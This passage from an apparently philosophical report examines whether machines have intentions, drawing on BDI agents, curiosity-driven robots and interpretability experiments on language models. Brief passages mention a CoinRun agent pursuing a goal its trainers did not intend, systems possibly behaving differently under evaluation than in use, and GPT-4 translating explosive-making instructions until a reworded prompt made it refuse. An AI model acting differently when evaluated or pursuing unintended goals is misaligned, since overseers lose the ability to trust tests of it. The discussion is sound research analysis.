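Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned part of Bratman's theory into logic. They took belief and goal as basic and defined intention in terms of them. An agent believes that various futures are possible and chooses some of them. Its goals are whatever is true in all the futures it has chosen. Commitment comes in with the persistent goal:

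*P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))*

Here *x* is the agent and *p* is a statement, such as "the robot is on its dock". *BEL* means that *x* believes *p*, and *GOAL* means that *x* has *p* as a goal. *LATER p* means that *p* is false now but will be true at some time. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and □ mean "not", "and", "or" and "always". *BEFORE(A, B)* means that if *B* ever comes true, *A* comes true first.

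So a robot has a persistent goal of being on its dock if it has the goal of being there later, believes it is not there yet, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that it has arrived or that it never can. Intending to perform an action, *a*, is a special case:

*INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS(a))?; a))*

*HAPPENS(a)* means that *a* comes next, and *DONE* means that the agent has just completed the sequence in brackets. The question mark stands for a check that the statement before it is true, and the semicolon means "and then". Intending an action therefore means having a persistent goal of doing it just after believing one is about to do it. Cohen and Levesque separately defined intending a result, such as being charged by noon, without having chosen an action to achieve it.

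The belief condition in the second formula rules out some accidents. If a dog knocks the robot onto its dock while the robot is sweeping, the robot has not carried out an intention to dock, because it did not believe it was about to dock. But the condition doesn't rule out every case of luck. Smith reached England only because a hijacker diverted his plane, but he had believed from the start that he was about to fly there. By this definition, he carried out his intention, so the definition does not explain what Davidson meant by "in the right way".

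The logic handles side effects better. For example, a woman may intend to have a tooth filled and believe it will hurt. She doesn't intend the pain, and the definition doesn't imply that she does. If she learns that an injection will prevent it, she can stop expecting pain without giving up anything she was committed to.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) describes faults that Munindar Singh found in the theory and tries to repair them. The theory requires a persistent goal to be something the agent believes is not yet true. A robot that has just beeped believes that it has beeped, so it cannot intend to beep again straight away, and the same holds for any other action. Singh also objected to a theorem about when persistent goals come true, because it implied that they would do so even if the agent never tried to achieve them. Creel's repair adds a condition about what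 the agent expects to achieve.

### A control loop with beliefs, desires and intentions

Cohen and Levesque specified in logic how an agent should behave, but a program that had to prove each step could take too long to act. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a more practical design in *BDI Agents*. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its information about the world as beliefs, its objectives as desires, and its currently chosen courses of action as intentions. It also has a library of plans, each listing the event that triggers it, the conditions it needs, and its actions or smaller goals.

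Suppose an engineer rebuilds the cleaning robot in this way, and its battery falls to 19 per cent while it is cleaning the bedroom. The program goes through a loop:

1. It reads the new event, "battery low", and finds the plans that this event triggers. One leads to the dock in the hall and another to a charging mat in the kitchen.
2. It compares these options and selects the dock, which is nearer.
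3. It adds the docking plan to its intentions and suspends the cleaning plan.
4. It performs the next single action, which is to turn towards the bedroom door.
5. It collects any events that have happened meanwhile. A sensor reports that the door is shut.
6. It removes any goal or intention that it has fulfilled, and there are none yet.
7. It removes any that it now counts as impossible. If it has a plan for opening doors, docking stays on the list.

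The loop then starts again. The docking plan includes the smaller goal of reaching the hall, so the program has to look for a plan to get there. This corresponds to Bratman's view that once we intend to do something, we have to work out how to do it. Before adding a new intention, the program also checks that it is compatible with the existing ones, which corresponds to his view that our intentions rule out conflicting options.

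The engineer decides how readily a robot reconsiders an intention. Rao and Georgeff describe three policies. A blindly committed robot ignores any information that conflicts with its plan, and would keep driving at the closed door. A single-minded robot gives up the trip if it comes to believe it can't reach the dock. An open-minded robot also gives it up if its desires change, for example because the owner tells it to finish cleaning before guests arrive.

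Each policy has drawbacks. A robot that reconsidered every option after each event might never reach the dock, while one that never reconsidered its plan might drive to a dock that someone had unplugged. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff compared such policies in a simulated world where opportunities appeared and vanished. Agents that seldom reconsidered did better when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered more often did better when it changed fast. This supports Bratman's idea that commitment is useful to a reasoner with limited time, whatever it is made of.

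Rao and Georgeff's largest example was OASIS, a system on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several for jobs such as modelling the wind, with up to 70 or 80 running at once. The agent that put the aircraft in order was single-minded. It kept to its sequence, even if the wind changed, until all the aircraft had landed or it calculated that the next one could not arrive on time.

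Naming part of a program an intention does not make it one. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested replacing the name with a meaningless code and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. BDI agents do fairly well on this test. If we renamed the list of intentions "G0034", the program would still use it to set smaller goals, exclude conflicting plans and keep the robot on course.

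The list does not show where those goals came from. The airport's agents tried to land aircraft on time because people had asked for that. This alone doesn't make their intentions defective. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, points out that people form intentions from duties and other people's orders as well as their own desires, and he objects to the BDI habit of calling every goal a desire. A nurse who gives an injection because a doctor ordered it still intends to give it. But the nurse could refuse, while a BDI agent can refuse only if its program provides a reason and a way to do so.

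### Does "intention" mean less in a program?

Bridewell argues that the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" mean less in these systems than in ordinary speech. If you know that a woman plans to paint her fence, you can predict that she will notice clouds and damp wood. But you may know which intentions a BDI agent stores and still be unable to predict what it will treat as important. The rebuilt robot responds only to events that somebody has connected to its plans.

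Some of the formal terms also depart from ordinary usage. Rao and Georgeff note that an agent in Cohen and Levesque's logic desires whatever it believes. The agent chooses only futures it thinks possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the futures it chooses. If a robot is certain that the power will be cut, the power cut happens in all of those futures and so counts as one of its goals.

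Bridewell lists other things we expect of an intention. One is skill. A beginner who hits the bullseye with one dart out of three was trying to, but we hesitate to say she did it intentionally. We also expect people to know when they are carrying out an intention. In one of his examples, Amelia intends to give away a coat, can't find it, and takes a box of other things to a donation centre. Her mother had already put the coat in the box, so Amelia gives it away without knowing. Intentions also guide attention, so a driver intent on changing the radio station may miss a clearly marked exit.

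Bridewell checks these expectations against AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had the skill, and it could report its move, since making the move and reporting it were the same thing. But he says it chose each move in isolation and stored no deliberation that affected later play. This is a slight overstatement, because AlphaGo kept the part of its search that followed from the move it had played. Still, those saved calculations did not commit it to any later move, so it lacked the commitment that Bratman considered the most important feature.

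Engineers can add some of the missing features. *What do you really want to do?* (Gomez, Sridharan and Riley, 2020) describes a robot architecture that limits reasoning to the knowledge and observations relevant to the current goal. Suppose a robot has to carry two books to a library, one at a time. If it delivers the first and sees the second already there, it should stop, because the rest of its plan is now pointless. A robot that checked only whether each step had succeeded would go back for the second book.

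The builders can reply that they never claimed to copy everything we mean by "intention". Cohen and Levesque said that their principles provide specifications for artificial agents and "approximate a theory of human action". Rao and Georgeff defend the vocabulary as useful. When engineers replaced the rules that represented a pilot's reasoning in an air-combat simulator with BDI plans, the time needed to change tactics fell from two months to less than a day. Creel cites the computer scientist John McCarthy, who held that we may ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

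McCarthy's test gives a mixed result for the rebuilt robot. If we say that it intends to dock, we can correctly expect it to look for another route and put off conflicting jobs, but we would be wrong to expect it to notice a newly frayed charging cable. That result is good enough for engineering, but it doesn't show that the robot has the same kind of state as a person. Bridewell proposes building a model of intention, checking that it works as designed, declaring it inadequate anyway, and then adding whatever is missing. He accepts that a particular machine may need only some of the features.

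### IDA and William James

Around 2000, Stan Franklin and his colleagues at the University of Memphis built the program IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, for the US Navy. IDA was meant to negotiate new jobs by email with sailors who were finishing a posting, as Navy staff did. Franklin based its decision-making on William James's account of voluntary action.

James wrote in 1890 about getting out of a warm bed on a cold morning. We may lie there for an hour, arguing with ourselves, and then suddenly find that we have got up. He thought this happens when we think of getting up and no opposing idea occurs to us at that moment. In his view, the idea of an act leads to the act unless something blocks it, so no separate push from the will is needed.

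In IDA, small programs serve as these ideas. One proposes offering a sailor a particular job, and the system broadcasts the proposal to all the others and starts a timer. If none of them objects before time runs out, IDA makes the offer. If one objects, perhaps because the move would cost too much, the timer stops, and another program may propose a different job. A rejected proposal can come back, but the timer is shorter in each new round, which helps prevent an endless cycle of proposals and objections.

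This gives IDA a stage that the ordinary cleaning robot lacks, between considering an act and doing it, when the act can still be dropped. In the terms Brass and Haggard used for people, IDA decides whether to act as well as what to do. Following Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, Franklin called a broadcast proposal "conscious" because every part of the system could respond to it. He did not claim that IDA felt anything. The Navy's policies, the sailor's preferences and the cost of moving supplied the considerations for and against each job. IDA could reject a job on these grounds, but it couldn't acquire new ones.

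### Machines that acquire interests

Riccardo Manzotti and Vincenzo Tagliasco proposed in 2005 that robots should develop new motivations from experience. They gave a robot with a camera a built-in interest in bright colours and showed it coloured shapes. The robot later kept looking at those shapes when they were shown without colour. Nobody had programmed an interest in those shapes, but it grew out of the built-in interest in colour, much as a dog comes to care about the sound of a tin opener because it already cares about food.

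Other researchers reward a learning program for discovering things. The program tries to predict what it will sense next, and its error, *e*, is the difference between the prediction and what happens. The simplest scheme rewards surprise:

*r(t) = e(t),*

where *r(t)* is the reward at time *t*. A program trained this way learns to seek out whatever it predicts badly. It may therefore get stuck watching a television that shows random pictures, because it will never learn to predict them. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1991 that programs should be rewarded for improving instead. In a common version of this idea,

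*r(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t),*

where *ē* is the average error over a recent period and *τ* is the time between the two periods. Suppose the cleaning robot tries to predict its camera images in three places:

| Place | Earlier average error | Error now | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, which it knows well | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Kitchen, which it is learning | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
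| Window with a flickering light | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

(For simplicity, the current error equals the current average.) A robot seeking surprise would go to the window, but one seeking learning progress would go to the kitchen until it had learned all it could there. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used learning progress to control a Sony Aibo, a robot dog, on a play mat with toys. It concentrated on different activities in turn, such as biting one toy or hitting another, without anyone setting the order.

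The designers of such a robot choose what counts as progress but not the kitchen or the toy, so its goals come more from its own history than those of OASIS do. But nothing commits the robot to what interests it. It leaves the kitchen when its predictions stop improving, even if it is halfway through exploring a cupboard. Castelfranchi would also ask whether it has a goal at all. He distinguishes representing a goal and comparing it with the world from repeating whatever has led to an expected reward, and the robot may do only the latter. An engineer could add a BDI agent's list of intentions to make the robot finish what it starts, but would then have to decide which passing interests should go on the list.

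### Chadderdon's scale

These machines differ in so many ways that asking whether they have volition may be too crude. Chadderdon, in *Assessing Machine Volition*, proposes asking how much they have. He defines volition as the capacity for adaptive decision-making and divides it into four main levels:

- Level 0 covers things without goals, from rocks to running engines.
- Level 1 covers systems with fixed goals, such as thermostats and insects.
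- Level 2 begins with learning and adds working memory, long-term memory and the ability to consider an action before taking it.
- Level 3 covers social signals, handling objects, language and writing.

Each step has a test question, and we start at the bottom and stop at the first "no". The ghosts in the video game Pac-Man move by themselves, respond to their surroundings and chase the player. They run away when the player has eaten a power pellet, so they have different goals in different conditions. But they never learn new things to approach or avoid. Chadderdon places them at 1.1, with single-celled organisms and, roughly, insects. He places the Aibo at 2.0 because its owners could train it with praise and scolding.

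The order of the questions produces some odd results. The cleaning robot stops at 1.1 because it doesn't learn, although it compares routes before moving, which is a level 2.3 ability. An animal must be able to pick things up before it can get credit for language, so a talking dolphin would get none. Chadderdon says a chess program could arguably belong at 0.0, the same level as rocks, because it often sits idle until someone presses a key. He concedes that volition has more than one dimension, and a separate score for each would avoid these problems.

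The scale also does little to measure the ability to hold an action back or keep it up against temptation, which is central to volition as defined here. And because Chadderdon assumes a functionalist view of the mind, a high score would not persuade anyone who thinks functional tests detect only the outward signs of a will.

### Plans stored outside a language model

Chadderdon judged the chatbots of his day as harshly as chess programs, because they too waited for someone to type. Today's language-model agents can work for hours once started. A language model produces text in response to text and does not by itself keep a record from one job to the next, so engineers surround it with an ordinary program that stores the goal, the plan and the results so far.

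Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a room in Leeds for a meeting of 40 people. The surrounding program saves this goal, and the model writes a list of tasks: find venues, ask for prices, book one. The program gives the model the goal and the list, and the model responds with an action, such as a web search. The program runs the search, saves the result and calls the model again. If the best venue is full, the model rewrites the list. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, reports that most current designs use this kind of loop of planning, acting, observing, evaluating and refining.

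The saved list does much of what Bratman described. It preserves the result of earlier deliberation, and each item gives the model a problem to solve. It resists reconsideration less reliably. A BDI agent has explicit rules for dropping an intention, but unless engineers add similar rules here, the model may rewrite the list whenever it reads it. Ferreira (2026) warns in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a language model can reason fluently without keeping lasting commitments.

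Haidemariam makes the stronger claim that these agents form, maintain and revise their own goals. In the Leeds example, the agent invents and revises the smaller goals, but the user supplied the main one. Ferreira thinks most current agents still rely on a request, a schedule or some other outside event to start them. He asks what it would take for an agent to decide whether to act at all. An assistant might notice a serious warning from a work computer system, a health alert because its user has sat still for hours, and a burst of messages about a school event. It would have to judge which to raise now, which to leave until later and when to stay silent. Ferreira offers a theory of how to build such an agent but reports no tests of one.

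Storing the plan outside the model also makes it hard to say whose intention it is. If someone changed "Leeds" to "York" in the saved goal and the list overnight, the agent would probably look for rooms in York the next morning without detecting the change. A woman who found the same change in her diary might well remember that she had meant Leeds. This is Anderson's composition problem again. If the file is part of the agent, the agent has a lasting state that guides what it does. If the agent is only the model, the file is more like a note someone else hands it each morning, and any intention of its own would have to lie in what happens inside the model as it reads.

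## Do language models have inner states that work as intentions?

Researchers can record the numbers a language model calculates, change some of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a person. They can therefore test part of the symptom objection by looking for an internal state that produces the output and checking what happens when they remove it.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

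A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It could start the second line of a rhyming couplet without planning the ending, and find a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. The finished couplet might be the same either way.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers studied this process with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that redescribes the model's activity in terms of 30 million features. Many features respond to something people can name, such as the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model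 had written any of the second.

Activity that precedes an act may not cause it, as the dispute over the readiness potential showed, so the researchers also intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the likely ending changed again, but only if they made the change at the newline token. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, sometimes breaking the rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "light", it had originally written about the peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

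Within a single line, this state does some of what Bratman expects of an intention. It exists before the act, it gives the model a problem to solve (how to get to "rabbit"), and it affects the words in between, such as the "like" that introduces the comparison. The experiments don't show whether the model would keep the planned word if a better one came up halfway through, and the plan has no further role once the line is finished. The researchers also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

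### Smaller models that rhyme without a visible plan

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in four open models, which anyone can download and alter. They have 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Jacopin estimates that they are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. He combined the models with six open transcoders to make seven test cases.

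In all seven cases, steering the rhyme worked at only one position, as it had in Claude. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and steering at the newline had no effect. Steering so close to the rhyme looks more like forcing the next word than changing a plan. The injected word became likely enough to change the model's output in only two cases, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

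Jacopin then let the models compose a whole line while he injected a word at the newline. In one set of 720 lines, 703 began with the injected word, and the rhyme six words later did not change. He had chosen his features by the words they make more likely, so he might have missed features that hold a plan without making a word more likely. He therefore ran a test without a transcoder, replacing all the activity at the newline with activity from a nearly identical poem that required a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

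Jacopin treats this as a limit on the Anthropic result, not a refutation. He notes that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that planning emerges as models get larger. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The tests alter a model's activity at a single early token to see whether the rhyme changes several words later. Jacopin reports that it does. But the altered token is sometimes the last word of the first line, so the intervention may be changing the model's record of what it has to rhyme with rather than a plan.

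Jacopin's models never rhymed with a bare prompt, but they rhymed 78 per cent of the time with suitable priming. If they lack a plan at the newline, they and Claude are a modest real example of what Block had to invent: two systems that produce similar output through different processes. A reader could not tell from the couplets alone which system had planned.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its earlier inner states when it is asked if it meant to say something. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's own answer, and asked if the model had meant to say it or if it was an accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

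A model could judge whether a word was its own by rereading the conversation and calculating what it would have said. It could also consult what it had already calculated, which Lindsey calls its "intentions", in quotation marks. To test whether the model used the earlier calculation, he recorded its pattern of activity for "bread" and subtracted the average pattern for many other words. He then added the result to the model's activity as it read the sentence, before it reached the typed-in word. The model then tended to accept "bread" as its own word, and it made up a reason for having thought of it.

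Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used several controls:

- Injecting an unrelated word tested whether any disturbance would do.
- Injecting the right word later, while the model was reading the question about its answer, did not have a similar effect.
- Asking the model to copy out the sentence tested whether the injection had simply overwritten what it read.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time of the tests, and weaker in many others. Some of the scoring was generous, because Lindsey did not count a model as disowning the word if it first claimed the word and then took the claim back. He also compared the models using the settings that produced the largest effect in each.

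The timing differs from the human case, where a late beep shifts people's reports of when they intended a movement. But the test doesn't show that the model knows what it intended. Lindsey typed in "bread" himself, so the injected state did not cause the word that the model then claimed. The model's answer depended on whether an earlier state matched the word. That is a reasonable way to check authorship, but a researcher can fool it. The injection might also have worked by making bread seem to be a topic of the conversation, and the fact that the model copied out the sentence correctly doesn't rule that out. Lindsey supports his reading by pointing out that he recorded the patterns when the model was about to talk about the word.

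In another experiment, he told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, and almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. Other researchers have since found similar detection in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts and found that a Qwen and a Llama model often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in a Qwen model's middle layers that fade before the output, so the model may detect more injections than its answers show.

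*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether they do so by representing their own states. They might only react to something irregular and then report it. As evidence for this simpler explanation, *Latent Introspection* mentions that models that could detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matching changes to the text they were reading. Lindsey says he has not directly shown that the models represent their own states, and that failures of introspection are still the norm.

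Lindsey also tested whether models can control what they represent. He asked them to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The internal pattern for "aquariums" was stronger when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to, but it was above its usual level in both cases. So an instruction can change a model's inner activity without changing the words it writes. Holding something in mind or keeping it out is a small part of volition, and in these tests the experimenter's instruction started it each time.

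### What an inner cause proves

Researchers found a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was present before the model wrote a line of verse, and changing that state changed the line. Block's look-up table has no such state. In this case, Claude therefore has more than the outward signs of a plan, because it also has an inner state that functions partly as one.

But that doesn't answer the symptom objection to functionalism, because an intervention can show that a state plays a certain role but not that playing the role is enough for an intention. The researchers identified the "rabbit" features by what activates them and what they lead to, just as doctors once knew polio only as "whatever causes this paralysis". Searle could accept every result and still say that one formal state steers the production of other symbols. More experiments of the same kind would not change his mind, because he disagrees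 with functionalists about what an intention is.

For a functionalist, experiments could show how much of an intention's role the state plays. Researchers could introduce a better rhyme halfway through a line and see whether the model keeps to its plan, or add a reason to abandon the rhyme and see whether the plan disappears. They would also need to study the model undisturbed, since a strong injection may show only how it reacts to an unnatural disturbance. The same doubt applies to brain stimulation when an electrode makes a patient feel an urge.

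### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Companies often don't let outsiders examine the inside of their models, but Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition of intention that people can also apply from the outside. It concerns the intention with which an agent acts, as when someone sands a fence in order to paint it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action when another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would leave the garage alone if he could have the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

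In simplified form, an agent that does *a* intends the outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative action, *b*, such that

*E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(b), with Y guaranteed],*

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. *U* measures how good the result is for the agent, and *E* means the average the agent expects. Suppose that for the cleaning robot a full battery is worth 10, an hour of sweeping is worth 3, and the trip to the dock costs 1. Docking is then worth 9 and sweeping 3. If the battery were going to be charged anyway, sweeping would be worth 13, which is more than 9, so the robot intends to charge. Its wheels also leave marks on the rug, which are worth nothing to it. Guaranteeing the marks leaves sweeping at 3, so it doesn't intend them. The condition about smaller sets stops the marks from counting as intended just because someone lists them together with the charge.

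This definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which observers usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome and watch whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, whatever we change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change.

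They apply the behavioural version to programs trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One program was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not its intention. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was. On the original levels, both programs would have appeared to be trying to get the coin.

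Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user said "apple", and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. By their test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

The behavioural test is much better than watching an agent succeed, because it shows which results the agent's behaviour depends on. But Block's look-up-table robot would pass it, because its table includes what to do after achieving the goal. The test also can't detect an intention that someone has not yet had a chance to act on, such as the spy's intention to defect.

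Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measures of agency and an "intention quotient" for agents that act under uncertainty. They are meant for deciding who is responsible after an autonomous system causes unintended harm. The quotient measures degrees of intention, whereas Ward and colleagues' definition only determines whether an intention is present.

### A score for functional intentionality

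Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader score called the Functional Intentionality Test. By "intentionality" they mean a pattern of goal-directed behaviour, not aboutness. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on five features:

- purpose (*P*), whether it keeps to a stable goal
- foresight (*F*), whether it anticipates consequences
- volition (*V*), whether it starts things without a prompt
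- temporal commitment (*T*), whether it persists through delays and interruptions
- coherence (*C*), whether its steps and explanations fit together

The score is the average:

*FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5*

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0, and levels 1 to 4 begin at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. The agent that looks for a meeting room in Leeds might get 3 for purpose, 2 for foresight, 1 for volition, 3 for commitment and 3 for coherence. Its overall score would then be 2.4, which is level 2.

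Chiappetta and Mahari want companies to supervise a system more closely the higher its level. They say the levels are not metaphysical claims, and they don't attribute consciousness, moral agency or legal personhood to any system. They have not yet tried the test, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

Even for its practical purpose, the average can hide a zero in one category. A system that never did anything without a prompt would get 0 for volition, but full marks for everything else would give it an average of 3.2 and place it at level 3. The score is also weak evidence about minds, since Block's look-up table could earn full marks. The title's claim that intentionality is a design decision is true of what the test measures. Engineers can lower an agent's commitment score by deleting its stored plans, but whether those plans were the agent's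 own intentions depends on whether the file that held them was part of the agent.

### Do a model's goals survive a change of wording?

An intention should persist through irrelevant changes. A woman who intends to paint her fence doesn't drop the plan because someone calls the fence a railing. If a model's apparent goals change with small changes in wording, it is harder to say that the model had settled on a goal.

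In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to. It refused when the prompt also included the user's claim to already know how to make the explosive. Their definition of intention, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed.

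Ward and colleagues give two more plausible explanations. GPT-4 may not have registered what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case its information changed but its goals stayed the same. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the new sentence, which should have made little difference, changed whether being helpful or avoiding harm took priority. We can't tell from the output which explanation is right, although examining the model's features might show whether it had identified the explosive the first time.

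In another example, a user who might be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat, but recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. Both answers make sense if the aim was to get the user medical help, so a changed answer can be evidence of a stable goal. To measure stability, researchers would have to repeatedly change the wording, both in ways that matter to the supposed goal and in ways that don't, and compare the answers. Ward and colleagues give single demonstrations and acknowledge that a model's responses can depend subtly on the prompt.

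The CoinRun program had a very stable goal, reaching the right-hand end, but its trainers thought they had given it a different one.

### Do language agents have beliefs and desires?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the main theories of belief and desire apply to some existing systems. They discuss language agents like the one that looked for a room in Leeds. Their example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident is an agent with a written biography and a growing record of its observations. One agent's biography gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

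Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go through the theories one at a time:

| Theory | What a belief or desire requires | Do language agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and to enter other mental states | Yes |
| Interpretationism, including Dennett's view | Behaviour that makes sense as rational in the light of the belief or desire | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same dispositions, plus dispositions to have conscious experiences | Borderline cases at least |
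| Representationalism | An inner representation with the right content and causal powers | Yes |
| Lewis's functionalism | A state that plays the role common sense describes | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state that plays the role found by the science of the human mind | Perhaps not |

Suppose an agent wants a party, believes that sending invitations will bring it about, and sends them because of that desire and belief. The agent seems to meet Davidson's conditions for intending, leaving aside what it means for the desire and belief to cause the action "in the right way." Its stored plan adds some of the commitment that Bratman describes.

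Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for representationalism is weaker than it looks. They point out that the English sentences in an agent's files can be true or false, as Fodor requires of inner representations. But English sentences have only derived intentionality. A defender would have to show that the sentences are also about parties for the agent, perhaps because of how its language model processes them. That brings back the question of whether training can ground a model's vectors.

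Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider puppets. A good puppeteer can make a marionette behave as if it had any given belief, but explaining each movement requires mentioning the puppeteer's thoughts about it. They suggest that a system has a mind only if its behaviour can be explained without mentioning someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. This condition excludes Block's table if programmers wrote every reply, but not if the table formed by accident. A language agent seems to meet the condition, because nobody thought about each invitation before the agent sent it.

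Their conclusion applies to whole agents, and they doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as one. If they are right, Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" is an odd case, because it partly functions as an intention in something that may not want anything.

### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not the sort of thing that can be morally responsible. In outline:

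1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality, which is roughly what this report calls original intentionality, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
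5. Therefore they are not morally responsible for what they produce.

The title refers to the last step in producing a token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)*

Here *z(i)* is the score of token *i*, the sum covers all the tokens, and the temperature, *T*, controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. If the only candidates were "rabbit", with a score of 2, and "habit", with a score of 1, a temperature of 1 would give "rabbit" a probability of 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.88. Keshet points out that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result, even though this random step may look like a choice between alternatives.

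He is right, for the same reason that a random delay would not give the cleaning robot a will of its own. But randomness doesn't rule out choice. If Schurger's model is correct, chance helps determine when a person flexes a wrist, yet the person may still have chosen to take part in the experiment. The random step is also optional. In the main rhyming example, the researchers always took the most probable token, and the model still prepared for "rabbit" a line in advance. If anything in a language model resembles choosing, we should look for it in the computation that sets the scores.

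Keshet would reply that the whole process is still statistical selection, including the intermediate steps that newer models write out before answering. That describes what training rewards, a good prediction of the next token, but not how a trained model makes the prediction. One way to predict the end of a rhyming line is to pick a word early and write towards it. Keshet's answer to functionalists, that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, similarly overlooks their requirement that the system also have the right inner states. The rhyme experiments looked for such a state.

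Keshet claims that models can't regard their outputs as their own, and that producing an output involves no self-reference or ownership. Experiments can partly test this. Lindsey's results suggest that some models do track, unreliably, whether a word fits what they had been about to say. This falls well short of what Keshet means by ownership, which includes being able to answer for an action and recognise it as a success or failure. A model doesn't answer for the word "bread" by accepting it as its own because a researcher has altered the model's activity.

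Keshet's case that models lack intentionality relies mainly on Searle and on Harnad's grounding problem, so it is as strong as their arguments. His remarks about commitment don't depend on them. He notes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. He offers this as an example rather than a measurement, and people are inconsistent about promises too. But a person can remember a promise the next day and feel bound by it, while Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" only has to last until the line is finished.

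## Can a machine's intentions be its own if people designed and trained it?

Even if a machine keeps to a plan for years, the plan may have come from its makers. The mathematician Ada Lovelace raised this worry in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

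In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. He replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether a person, a book or a machine causes the surprise.

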